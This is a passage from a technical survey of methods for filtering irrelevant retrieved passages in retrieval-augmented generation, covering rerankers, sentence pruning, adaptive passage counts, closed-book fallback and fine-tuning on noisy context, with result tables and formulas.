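A retrieved passage is harder to filter than a triple because it often contains one useful sentence among several useless ones. The designer of a passage filter has to decide what to score, what does the scoring, and how much text to keep. The filter runs between the retriever and the language model, so it also works with commercial models that its designer can't retrain.

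### What to score

Most systems score whole passages. The retriever computes the passages' vectors before it receives any question. A reranker processes the question and a passage together, which would take too long for a whole collection but is practical for the few dozen passages that the retriever returns. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes one example, the relevance estimator in Kim and Lee's RE-RAG system. It takes the question and one passage as input, and learns to output "true" if the passage is relevant and "false" if it isn't. The probability of "true" is the passage's score, and only the $k$ highest-scoring passages go into the prompt.

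Even a relevant passage may consist mostly of irrelevant text. *Provence* (Chirkova, Formal et al., 2025) therefore removes individual sentences. Its model, a fine-tuned version of the text encoder DeBERTa, reads the question and a passage together and gives each token a probability of being useful. Provence keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens have probabilities above a threshold. The model also outputs a relevance score for the whole passage in the same run, so it can replace the reranker, and removing sentences then adds almost no computation.

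Reading the sentences together helps because one sentence often depends on another. In one of Chirkova and colleagues' tests, the question is which library the experiments used, and the answer is "Experiments were conducted using a library. Its name is Bergen." The second sentence looks irrelevant when read alone. DSLR, an earlier filter, scores each sentence separately. When Chirkova and colleagues ran it with a comparable reranker and removed about 84% of the text, accuracy on HotpotQA was 50.7%, compared with 54.8% for Provence, which reads the sentences together.

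They tested Provence on seven datasets, with Llama-2-7B answering from the five best passages:

| Dataset | Full passages | Pruned, $T = 0.1$ | Pruned, $T = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71.8% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| HotpotQA | 57.0% | 56.7% | 56.0% |
| TyDi QA | 73.9% | 70.5% | 73.6% |
| PopQA | 57.8% | 59.3% | 59.5% |
| SyllabusQA (course information) | 52.9% | 49.8% | 51.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 80.7% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
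| RGB (news) | 93.5% | 94.4% | 96.3% |

The lower threshold removed 49–69% of the text and the higher one 67–82%, yet accuracy never changed by more than 3.4 points. The main benefit was speed, since removing half the text let models generate answers up to twice as fast. The largest gain with the higher threshold was on RGB, the only dataset that deliberately includes irrelevant passages (two of the five for each question).

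Removing sentences can also change what a passage implies. In one example from the paper, the question is what the Tower of London was originally used for. Provence kept a sentence about monarchs imprisoning people there but dropped a later one explaining that holding prisoners was originally an incidental role. Without the later sentence, the passage wrongly suggests that the answer is "a prison".

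A filter can also write a new text from the passages. The rewriter that Qiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Supportiveness-based Knowledge Rewriting for Retrieval-augmented Language Modeling*, trained from Mistral-7B reads the question and the five best passages. It then writes a note that replaces them, or just the word "irrelevant". The notes are less than a seventh as long as the passages. These are average scores over six datasets:

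| Outside text in the prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 40.0% |
| Best passage | 38.3% | 48.5% |
| Five best passages | 33.6% | 48.9% |
| Note written from the five passages | 43.6% | 52.2% |

Replacing the five passages with the note raised the smaller model's score by 10 points and the larger model's by 3.3. For the smaller model, simply providing one passage instead of five produced nearly half of that gain.

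The rewriter may add facts to the note from its own memory, or invent them. One result suggests that this rewriter adds little from memory. On Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B scored 19.6% without passages and 10.3% with random passages. Notes written from the random passages brought its score back to the level without passages, but no higher.

Some recent systems restructure the text more thoroughly. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, lists methods that turn retrieved documents into a knowledge graph or a relational database before the model uses them.

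### What does the scoring

The scores that take the least computation come from the search itself, but they fail on topical distractors, the passages that matter most. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested BM25, which scores shared words, and the similarity between embeddings. Both were almost perfect at separating useful documents from documents retrieved for other questions, but did no better than chance when the useless documents came from a search for the same question. A filter that relies on such scores will therefore remove random passages, which do little harm when a gold passage is also present, and keep many topical distractors.

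Rerankers can do better because they read the question and the passage together, but they need more computation. *Embedding-Based Context-Aware Reranker* (2025) points out that most of them feed the full text of every candidate into a large pretrained model. Some score one passage at a time, as RE-RAG does. Others compare passages in pairs or ask a language model for a complete ranking.

An NLI (entailment) model can also filter passages. It takes the passage as the premise and the question combined with a proposed answer as the hypothesis, and drops the passage if it doesn't entail the hypothesis. Chirkova and colleagues report that Yoran and colleagues tried this in 2024 and found that it sometimes removed relevant passages too. One likely reason is that a question may need several passages, none of which entails the answer by itself.

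*BlendFilter* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed having the language model itself judge the passages. How strict the filter is then depends on the instructions. In *FAIR-RAG* (2025), the model is instructed to keep a document when in doubt. For a question about Terry Richardson's age, the model should keep a document about him even if it gives no birth date, but drop one about Tony Richardson. This protects against namesakes, which often misled models in the MISLEADQA experiments, but deliberately lets through other topical distractors, such as a passage about the right person in the wrong year.

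### How many items to keep

The simplest rule is to keep a fixed number of passages or tokens. Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, tried several budgets with GPT-4o, on 100 questions from each of three datasets:

| Text in the prompt | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 49 | 83 |
| Best 1,000 tokens | 60 | 54 | 94 |
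| Best 5,000 tokens | 66 | 59 | 93 |
| Best 25,000 tokens | 67 | 62 | 93 |
| Everything (about 110,000 tokens) | 45 | 41 | 61 |

On two of the three datasets, the model did worse with all the retrieved passages than with none. But changing the token budget between 5,000 and 25,000 tokens made little difference.

A fixed budget works less well when questions need very different amounts of text. A question such as "Which colleges in California have over 10,000 students?" may need dozens of passages. Taguchi and colleagues propose Adaptive-k, which sets the number of passages for each question by finding the largest gap in the sorted similarity scores. If the scores are 0.82, 0.80, 0.61, 0.60 and so on, the largest gap comes after the second passage. Adaptive-k keeps those two and adds the next five in case the gap came too early. It ignores gaps among the lowest-scoring tenth of passages.

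On questions that require collecting many facts, Adaptive-k retrieved 76% of the relevant text when there were 5,000 tokens of it and 67% when there were 50,000. Retrieving a fixed 5,000 tokens captured 52% and 8%, respectively. On ordinary factual questions, Adaptive-k had no clear advantage. It selected about 950 tokens on average and scored 63 on HotpotQA and 54 on Natural Questions, close to the scores with a fixed 1,000 tokens. Adaptive-k also depends heavily on the embedding model. Switching to a different one reduced the share of relevant passages it retrieved on HotpotQA from 71% to 6%.

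Song, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k*, argue that a single gap in the scores is too crude for questions that need several passages. They first locate a bend in the curve of sorted scores, then test cut-offs near it. For each cut-off, they fit a statistical distribution to all the scores below it, and they choose the one with the best fit. They reason that irrelevant passages alone produce a smooth tail of low scores, which any relevant passages left among them would disturb.

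On 2WikiMultihopQA, this raised recall, the share of relevant passages kept, from 64% with Adaptive-k to 94%, and answer accuracy from 47.5% to 58.6%. On the simpler WebQuestions, recall rose from 76% to 94%, but accuracy rose only from 78.2% to 79.7%. About half of the passages the new method kept were irrelevant, so its gains came from dropping fewer passages. *Cluster-based Adaptive Retrieval* (2025) also looks for natural breaks in the scores, by grouping them into clusters.

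The number can also come from the question alone. Xia, Yamangil and Wang (2026), in *Pre-retrieval Query Clustering for Adaptive Top-k Document Retrieval in RAG Systems*, assign each new question to a cluster of similar ones and look up how many documents that cluster needs. Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a classifier to predict whether a question needs two, three or four passages. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, this did worse than always retrieving five:

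| Passages given to the model | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| Top five | 14.1% |
| Top $k$, with $k$ predicted | 12.4% |
| Top $k$, with the true $k$ | 12.8% |
| $k$ passages chosen by a language model, with $k$ predicted | 15.3% |

Knowing the right number of passages to keep didn't help, because the retriever often ranked a needed passage so low that it was cut. The number became useful only when a language model picked the passages. When Iratni and colleagues also let that model decide the number, using a better retriever, the score was 17.1%, compared with 19.9% when the classifier decided.

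A single threshold works well only if a given score indicates the same relevance for every question. Chirkova and colleagues found that, for a filter based on embedding similarity, using a threshold often worked worse than keeping a fixed number of items, because the range of scores varied from question to question. Provence's probabilities were more comparable across questions, and the same two thresholds worked reasonably well on all seven datasets.

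*MAIN-RAG* (2025) instead adjusts the threshold to each question. A language model scores every document, and the system sets the threshold based on how the scores are distributed. For example, if three documents score 3.8, 2.5 and 4.2, a threshold at the mean of 3.5 would remove the second one. But a threshold at the mean always keeps at least one document, even if all of them are useless.

### Where the training labels come from

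A trained filter needs many examples of useful and useless text, and labelling them by hand is expensive. Chirkova and colleagues used Llama-3-8B to label the training data for their filter, Provence. They took 370,000 search queries, retrieved five passages for each, and asked the model to answer from one passage at a time, citing the sentences it used. They labelled the cited sentences useful and the rest useless. If the model wrote "No answer", they labelled the whole passage useless. They discarded answers that cited nothing.

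Asking for an answer with citations gave better labels than asking the model to list all relevant information. *XProvence* (2026) applies the same recipe to several languages. During training, Provence minimises

$$-\sum_{k} \log P(y_k \mid z_k) + \lambda\,(s - z_0)^2,$$

where $y_k$ is the label of token $k$ and $z_k$ the model's output for it. The second term keeps the new passage score $z_0$ close to the score $s$ from the original reranker, so that the model doesn't forget how to rank.

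Labels can also come from a text's effect on the language model that will use it. Measuring this effect usually involves perplexity, which is how unlikely a model finds a sequence of words. Perplexity equals 1 if the model is certain of every token, and rises as the tokens become less likely. Qiao and colleagues calculate the perplexity of the correct answer without outside text, $P_{\text{raw}}$, and with it, $P_{\text{ret}}$. A ratio $P_{\text{raw}}/P_{\text{ret}}$ above 1 means the text made the correct answer more likely.

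The ratio is misleading when the model already knows the answer. The perplexity is then near 1 from the start, so even a perfect passage can hardly lower it. Qiao and colleagues correct for this by dividing by a sigmoid function:

$$\text{supportiveness} = \frac{P_{\text{raw}}/P_{\text{ret}}}{\sigma(P_{\text{raw}})}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The correction raises the score by at most 37%, because perplexity is never below 1 and $\sigma(P_{\text{raw}})$ therefore lies between 0.73 and 1. A text that lowers the perplexity from 10 to 2 still scores about 5, while one that lowers it from 1.1 to 1.05 scores 1.4 instead of 1.05. The correction matters mostly near the cut-off of 1. When the original passages and all of GPT-4's rewrites score below 1, the rewriter's target output is "irrelevant". About 9% of the training examples have this label. A later training stage shows the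 rewriter pairs of notes and rewards it for preferring the more supportive one.

### Filtering and fusion for classification

*Exploring Knowledge Filtering for Retrieval-Augmented Discriminative Tasks* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to tasks in which the model picks a label from a fixed list. Across seven datasets, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), what type of thing a question asks about (TREC), or whether a text is positive or negative (the other five). For each input, a retriever finds the 30 most similar sentences in a Wikipedia collection, and the filter passes at most eight of them to the model.

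To label a retrieved sentence $k$ for an input $q$, they run a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters twice. The sentence counts as harmful if

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(\hat{y}(q,k))}{\mathrm{PPL}(\hat{y}(q))} > \theta,$$

where $\mathrm{PPL}$ is perplexity and $\theta$ is a threshold. If the perplexity rises from 1.25 to 1.67, for example, the ratio is 1.34. Unlike the supportiveness score, this formula uses the model's own output $\hat{y}$ instead of the correct answer. It therefore measures confidence, and a sentence that makes the model more certain of a wrong label would count as harmless.

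The paper compares four filters. The first asks the 8-billion-parameter model whether a sentence is harmful, and the second adds some labelled examples to the prompt. The third is a 1-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the labels. The fourth uses the small model's answer when that model is confident and otherwise asks the large model, with examples. Average accuracy was 82.2% without a filter and 82.6%, 82.9%, 83.2% and 83.9% with the four filters, in that order.

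The final step, prediction fusion, keeps one bad sentence from spoiling the whole prompt. The model classifies the input once for each remaining sentence, and the system adds up the resulting probabilities:

$$p(y \mid q) = \sum_{k} \lambda_k\, p(y \mid q, k), \qquad \lambda_k = \alpha\,\mathrm{sim}(q,k) + (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{harmless}).$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and there are two sentences. One has a similarity of 0.85 and a 0.93 probability of being harmless, so its weight is 0.89. The other's values are 0.63 and 0.72, so its weight is 0.675. If the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 with the first sentence and 0.3 with the second, the weighted totals are 1.00 for "positive" and 0.56 for "negative", so the label favored by the higher-weighted sentence wins.

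| Dataset | Unfiltered | Combined filter | Combined filter and fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.7% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| SST-5 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.7% |
| CR | 89.4% | 91.9% | 92.9% |
| MR | 87.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| MPQA | 86.3% | 88.4% | 89.5% |
| CoLA | 77.5% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| TREC | 90.8% | 92.0% | 93.4% |
| Average | 82.2% | 83.9% | 85.4% |

Filtering and fusion contributed about equally to the total gain of 3.2 points. Fusion depended on the filter, since it lowered accuracy on most datasets when the sentences were chosen at random.

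Qiang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the removal of harmful sentences, but their results only partly support this. On CR, the simplest filter removed just 12% of the harmful sentences, and most of what it removed was harmless, yet accuracy rose from 89.4% to 91.1%. The combined filter removed all of the harmful sentences but raised accuracy by only another 0.8 points. Either the labels don't reliably identify harmful sentences, or something else about the filtered prompts helped. The main comparison also lacks a closed-book result for the same fine-tuned Llama model, so it doesn't show whether the Wikipedia sentences were worth retrieving for these tasks.

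### When a filter stops paying

Whether a filter is worthwhile depends on how many irrelevant passages it removes and how many relevant ones it discards by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 80% of questions correctly without retrieval, 90% with relevant passages and 60% with irrelevant ones. If 60% of retrievals are relevant, using every retrieved passage gives an accuracy of $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.78$, which is lower than the 0.80 without retrieval.

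Now add a filter that keeps 90% of the relevant retrievals and drops 75% of the irrelevant ones. When it drops a retrieval, the model answers closed-book:

| Retrieval | Filter | Share of questions | Accuracy | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Keeps it | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.486 |
| Relevant | Drops it | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.048 |
| Irrelevant | Keeps it | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Irrelevant | Drops it | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
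| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.834 |

If the filter keeps a share $k$ of the relevant retrievals and drops a share $d$ of the irrelevant ones, accuracy is

$$0.80 + 0.06\,k - 0.08\,(1-d).$$

| Relevant kept | Irrelevant dropped | Accuracy | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.860 | Perfect filter |
| 90% | 75% | 0.834 | The filter above |
| 60% | 95% | 0.832 | Much stricter, nearly the same result |
| 90% | 32.5% | 0.800 | No better than closed-book |
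| 33% | 75% | 0.800 | No better than closed-book |
| 50% | 50% | 0.790 | Drops half of everything at random |
| 90% | 7.5% | 0.780 | No better than unfiltered |

Almost any filter works better here than using every retrieved passage, but only a reasonably good one works better than not retrieving at all. The random filter improves on the unfiltered system only because it replaces half of the retrievals with closed-book answers, which are better on average.

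The same filter can lose accuracy in a different system. Write $r$ for the share of retrievals that are relevant, $g$ for the gain from a relevant one over closed-book answers and $h$ for the harm from an irrelevant one. Filtering beats using everything when

$$(1-r)\,d\,h > r\,(1-k)\,g.$$

With $k = 0.9$ and $d = 0.75$, the filter stops helping once the retriever is right more than about 94% of the time. It also doesn't help if the retriever stays at 60% but irrelevant passages lower the model's accuracy by less than 2 points instead of 20. This second case is realistic, because several commercial models lost only a few points to whole irrelevant documents in the MUDDLE experiments.

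The calculation probably overstates the benefit of filtering, because it assumes that the irrelevant passages a filter misses are no worse than the ones it catches. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages that get past a reranker are especially distracting. If accuracy is 40% with the missed passages, and the average over all irrelevant ones is still 60%, the total falls from 0.834 to 0.814.

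The calculation also treats each retrieval as wholly relevant or wholly irrelevant, while real prompts usually mix the two. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval*, tested Llama-2-7B on 500 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The model got 23.6% exactly right with no passages, 43.2% with one gold passage and 8.0% with only irrelevant ones. With one gold passage and nine irrelevant ones, it got at most 26.6%. A filter that removed all nine irrelevant passages would match that accuracy even if it kept the gold passage only 15% of the time and otherwise left the prompt empty. However, Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and newer models tolerate irrelevant passages much better.

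### The arithmetic against controlled mixtures

Li and Ouyang (2025), in *How Does Knowledge Selection Help Retrieval Augmented Generation?*, tested real models with gold and distractor knowledge in controlled proportions. For 500 HotpotQA questions, Li and Ouyang started from all the candidate sentences in the dataset, of which only 6.5% were needed. They then included each needed sentence with one probability and each distractor with another. Every pair of probabilities simulates a different retriever and filter, and they ran hundreds of such pairs. These are the scores at the extremes, measured by word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1:

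| Model | No sentences | All sentences | Only the needed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.828 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.298 | 0.545 | 0.671 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.260 | 0.151 | 0.627 |

A filter could add at most the gap between the last two columns, which is 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.13 for Llama and 0.48 for Mistral. Only Mistral, like the invented model, does worse using everything than using nothing.

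These scores also give a rough estimate of how many needed sentences a filter can afford to lose. Suppose that it removes every distractor, and that a model's score rises in proportion to the share of needed sentences kept. To match the result with all sentences, the filter must then keep

$$\frac{\text{all} - \text{none}}{\text{needed only} - \text{none}}$$

of them, which is 88% for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Llama. For Mistral the result is negative, so even an empty prompt would be an improvement. A real filter also leaves some distractors in, so it would have to keep more than this.

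In a further experiment, Li and Ouyang removed one needed sentence per question from the list of correct ones, leaving an average of 1.4 out of 2.4, or 58%. They then simulated a filter that kept exactly the sentences on the shortened list. GPT-4o-mini scored lower with this filter than with all the sentences, which is consistent with the 88% estimate. A real filter could also drop needed sentences if its training labels miss some of the useful text.

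The models differed in the same way across the full set of mixtures. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama, recall was the best single predictor of score, and removing distractors while holding recall fixed made little difference. For Mistral, the best predictor was a measure that gives equal weight to recall and precision (the share of included sentences that were needed). All three models scored below their closed-book level when the prompt contained mostly distractors, so irrelevant text hurt even the strongest model. It hurt GPT-4o-mini less when the prompt also contained the needed sentences.

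The arithmetic fits less well on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker consults Wikipedia. The dataset marks one sentence as correct for each reply, although other sentences could support an equally good reply. With all candidate sentences in the prompt, even Mistral did better than with none. When recall was low, removing more of the sentences labeled as distractors made the replies worse. In the inequality, $h$ was negative for many of these sentences, meaning that they helped the model and filtering them out brought no gain.

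Li and Ouyang conclude that most developers should improve the retriever's recall first, because strong models gain little from a filter. They suspect that earlier studies found larger benefits because those studies used weaker models. The results from Qiao and colleagues fit this pattern, as filtering raised the small Llama model's score by 10 points and the large one's by 3.3.

*InfoGain-RAG* (2025) doesn't fit it. This system trains a reranker to estimate how much each document adds, then drops the documents that add too little. The table gives accuracy on TriviaQA:

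| Model | Ordinary retrieval | With reranking | With reranking and filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.9% | 68.2% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.9% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 67.8% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.7% | 71.2% | 74.6% |

Filtering added 3.4 points for the model with 405 billion parameters, slightly more than for the one with 8 billion. A possible reason, based on the inequality, is that although irrelevant text may harm a stronger model less, which lowers $h$, the model also knows more answers already, which lowers $g$, so wrongly dropping a passage does less harm. TriviaQA asks about widely known facts, and GPT-4o answered 83 of 100 of its questions closed-book in tests by Taguchi and colleagues. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.437 without the passages, so dropping a needed one could do much more harm.

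## Using no outside facts, or training the model to ignore bad ones

No filter catches every irrelevant passage, and the ones it misses tend to be the most distracting. A developer can reduce their effect by having the system answer some questions without retrieved text, or by making the model less sensitive to irrelevant text in its input.

### Falling back to the closed-book answer

Without outside text, Llama-2-13B correctly named the actor who plays Jason on the soap opera General Hospital. But when given a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who played a character called Cooper, it answered incorrectly. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, tried to prevent such errors by having the model answer twice, once with the passage and once without.

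A small natural language inference (NLI) model then checks whether the passage supports the answer based on it. If the NLI model gives entailment a probability of at least 0.5, the system keeps that answer. Otherwise, it uses the closed-book answer, which the language model produces without the passage. For questions that need several steps, the language model writes intermediate questions and answers, and the retrieved text has to entail all of them.

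These are the scores of Llama-2-13B, using each dataset's own measure:

| Dataset | Closed-book | Top search result | Top result, with fallback | Random passage | Random passage, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle (several steps) | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
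| Fermi (rough estimates) | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

With random passages, the fallback brought the score to within 0.2 points of the closed-book level on every dataset, recovering between 7 and 21 points. With the top search result, it turned a 6-point loss on StrategyQA into a small gain, but it also cut a 21-point gain on 2WikiMultihopQA to 7 points.

The NLI model was too strict. On 2WikiMultihopQA it gave entailment a probability below one third for 83% of the questions, yet retrieval raised accuracy on those questions by 12 points on average. Yoran and colleagues examined 25 cases per dataset in which retrieval had led to the right answer despite a low entailment score. In about half of them, the text entailed the answer and the NLI model missed it. In at least a third of the rest, the passage didn't directly entail the answer. A better NLI model would catch the entailments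 this one missed, but it would still reject passages that help by supplying only the part of an answer that the language model doesn't know.

### Predicting whether retrieval will help

Entailment is only an indirect sign that retrieval helped. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, try to predict the benefit itself, which they define as

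$$\text{gain} = \log\frac{Q(\text{answer with retrieved text})}{Q(\text{answer without it})},$$

where $Q$ is a measure of how well an answer matches the correct one. (They add a tiny constant to both values to avoid dividing by zero.) If the quality rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the gain is 0.69. If it falls, the gain is negative, which happened on more than 30% of HotpotQA questions. A system can use this by retrieving only when the predicted gain is above zero.

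The researchers tested many signals with Falcon3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B, giving the models five Wikipedia passages per question. The table shows how strongly some of these signals correlated with the actual gain, across 36 combinations of model, retriever, dataset and quality measure:

| Signal | When it becomes available | Correlation with actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the words in the question | Before the search | −0.08 to 0.14 |
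| Trained network that reads the question and passages | After the search | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| Probe of the language model's internal state | After the search | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| How much better the passages entail the new answer than the closed-book one | After both answers | 0.08 to 0.49 |
| How much less uncertain the model is with the passages | After both answers | −0.04 to 0.56 |
| Trained network that reads the question, passages and both answers | After both answers | 0.45 to 0.89 |

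The gain from retrieval depends on what the search returns and what the model already knows, so the question's wording is almost no help in predicting it. Entailment is a better predictor but still fairly weak. Dado and colleagues attribute this to the fact that entailment ignores the model's own knowledge.

The internal probe is the most practical of the stronger signals. It runs the language model on the question alone and again with the passages, using a small trained add-on for each run. It predicts how good each answer would be from the model's final internal state, then compares the two predictions to estimate the gain from the passages. The model doesn't have to write either answer, which saves 82–95% of the tokens it would otherwise generate, but the system still has to search for the passages.

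To see what these predictions are worth, the researchers had GPT-4o grade Falcon3's answers. The passages came from a BM25 keyword search:

| When the system uses the passages | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.380 | 0.317 | 0.623 |
| Always | 0.477 | 0.525 | 0.764 |
| When the network that reads question and passages predicts a gain | 0.491 | 0.519 | 0.765 |
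| When the internal probe predicts a gain | 0.501 | 0.530 | 0.782 |
| When the network that reads both answers predicts a gain | 0.492 | 0.513 | 0.773 |
| Whenever they actually help | 0.558 | 0.587 | 0.821 |

The probe improved on always retrieving by 0.024, 0.005 and 0.018, though the HotpotQA difference isn't statistically significant. Its decisions were right for 61–68% of the questions, only slightly better than the 59–67% for always retrieving, so it missed most of the possible improvement.

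Predicting the gain helps less when the retriever is good. With a stronger, embedding-based retriever, the probe brought Falcon3 no improvement on Natural Questions under two of the three automatic quality measures. It helped much more where retrieval did harm. Under the entailment-based measure, BM25 passages lowered Llama's score on Natural Questions from 0.439 to 0.329, and the probe raised it to 0.455. Under the other two measures, however, the same passages raised Llama's scores, so whether retrieval helps can depend on the measure.

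### Limits inside the network

A network can also limit the effect of a bad fact already in the input. K-BERT does this with its visible matrix, which keeps "Apple" from directly affecting unconnected words in the sentence about Tim Cook. Liu and colleagues explain that the matrix also shields the special token whose vector K-BERT uses to classify the sentence. The matrix adds no trainable parameters, so K-BERT can start from the weights of an ordinary BERT model.

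But the matrix depends only on where a fact is attached, so an irrelevant fact about Cook can affect the word "Cook" just as a relevant one can. This may be why the English version of K-BERT gained so little from automatically selected facts, even with the matrix. Bhana and van Zyl recommend adding facts "sparingly".

Attention weights add up to 1, so if they are spread only over facts, some fact gets weight even when all of them are irrelevant. *Leveraging Knowledge Bases in LSTMs for Improving Machine Reading* (Yang and Mitchell, 2019) solves this with a sentinel, an extra vector that can receive weight instead of a fact. The network reads a sentence word by word and looks up each word in WordNet and in NELL, a knowledge base built automatically from web pages. In "Santiago is charged with murder", the lookup for "Santiago" may return only the concept "city", although Santiago is a person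 here.

The network combines the concept vectors $v_i$ with the sentinel $s$, which it computes from its memory of the sentence:

$$m = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i + \beta s, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i + \beta = 1.$$

It then adds $m$ to its vector for the current word. When $\beta$ is close to 1, the looked-up concepts have almost no effect.

If "city" is the only candidate and there is no sentinel, it gets a weight of 1, however badly it fits. Adding a sentinel whose attention score is 3 points higher lowers that weight to $1/(1+e^3)$, or about 0.05. With 20 equally poor candidates, though, the sentinel gets only about half of the weight. A sentinel therefore works best after a filter has removed most of the irrelevant facts.

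Yang and Mitchell report that their system was better at finding entities and events in text than similar networks without a knowledge base. That comparison tests the knowledge and the sentinel together, so it doesn't show how much the sentinel contributed.

A more recent method, presented in *Making RALM Robust to Irrelevant Contexts via Layer Knowledge Guided Attention* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), adjusts attention over whole passages. It uses the knowledge in different layers of a language model to estimate how relevant each passage is and how confident each estimate is. It then uses these estimates to direct attention towards useful passages. Shi, Chen and colleagues report better results than existing methods.

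### Training on irrelevant text

Language models learn mostly from text without retrieved passages, so they get little training in ignoring bad ones. Yoran and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on a mixture of good and bad passages. For each question or intermediate step, they supplied the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage with equal probability, and trained the model to give the correct response in every case. They used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and about 400 to 500 from each of the other two datasets. Each training run took at most three and a half hours on a single GPU.

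To check that the mixture mattered, they also trained one model without passages and another with only top results:

| Dataset | No passages in training or testing | Top result: trained on top results | Top result: trained on the mixture | Random passage: trained on top results | Random passage: trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.1 | 46.3 | 45.7 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
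| 2WikiMultihopQA | 42.2 | 66.7 | 66.9 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | 69.8 | 69.0 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

After training on the mixture, the model did about as well with random passages as a similarly trained model did without any passages. It also kept nearly all of the benefit from good passages. But with low-ranked search results, training on the mixture instead of on top results changed the scores by only −0.3, 1.1 and 0.5 points. The mixture therefore clearly helped only with random passages, which are usually the easiest to ignore.

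The training may not carry over well to other tasks. On Bamboogle, which wasn't in the training data, the fine-tuned model scored 64.7 with the top search result, while the original model scored 68.0 with a prompt containing a few worked examples.

Examples in which the passage is always useful may cause part of the problem. Given random passages, the original model scored 28.2 on Natural Questions when the examples in its prompt contained no passages, but only 17.2 when each example came with its top search result. Yoran and colleagues suggest that such examples lead the model to rely too much on irrelevant text.

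Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar effect in a much larger model, which has 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any token. To teach the model to handle long inputs, the developers added synthetic questions answerable from supplied documents. Scores on standard long-input tests rose, but the model came to depend too heavily on whatever documents it received.

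The developers measured how much irrelevant documents reduce accuracy on factual questions, using prompts with four worked examples. One version of the prompt was closed-book, meaning it contained no documents. In the other, the worked examples came with documents that supported their answers, but the test question came with related documents that didn't contain its answer. These irrelevant documents reduced accuracy by 30–40% of its closed-book level. After the developers added training questions with irrelevant documents, the loss was 10%. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly closed-book would therefore score 42–49% with irrelevant documents before this training and 63% after it.

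This test is demanding because the worked examples encourage the model to look for answers in the documents. It also uses related documents instead of random ones, so the improvement is more relevant to real searches than the earlier study's gains on random passages. But the training repaired a weakness that other training data had made worse, so the size of the improvement may not apply to a model whose training was more balanced from the start.

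### The argument that attention holds fine-tuning back

Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that small models can't filter out irrelevant facts well and that ordinary fine-tuning is poorly suited to teaching large ones to. Their example is "Alice and Bob are running, Bob is exhausted. How does Bob feel?" To recognise that "exhausted" is relevant, a network has to connect it with both its subject, "Bob", and the question of how Bob feels. Attention compares tokens in pairs, but this judgement involves at least three tokens.

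For a network with one attention layer, they derive a lower limit on the capacity it needs to judge relevance without error:

$$m\,p\,h \gtrsim \frac{n\,b}{\log\log n}.$$

Here $n$ is the length of the text, $m$ is the size of each token's vector, $p$ is the vector's numerical precision in bits, $h$ is the number of heads, and $b$ is the number of bits per token that the judgement requires. The capacity needed grows almost in proportion to the length of the text.

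However, transformer-based rerankers have many layers, and for them the argument relies on a conjecture from earlier work. The limit also applies to a filter that never makes a mistake, but an imperfect filter can still be useful. Liu and colleagues accept that a language model with 32 layers should in theory have enough capacity.

Their argument about fine-tuning concerns the attention scores. Fine-tuning changes the score of token $x_j$ for token $x_i$ from $x_i^{\top}Wx_j$ to $x_i^{\top}(W+\Delta W)x_j$. Ideally, irrelevant tokens would lose all their weight while the relevant ones kept their proportions. But softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. To keep the proportions within an error of $\varepsilon$, the change in score can vary among the relevant tokens by at most about

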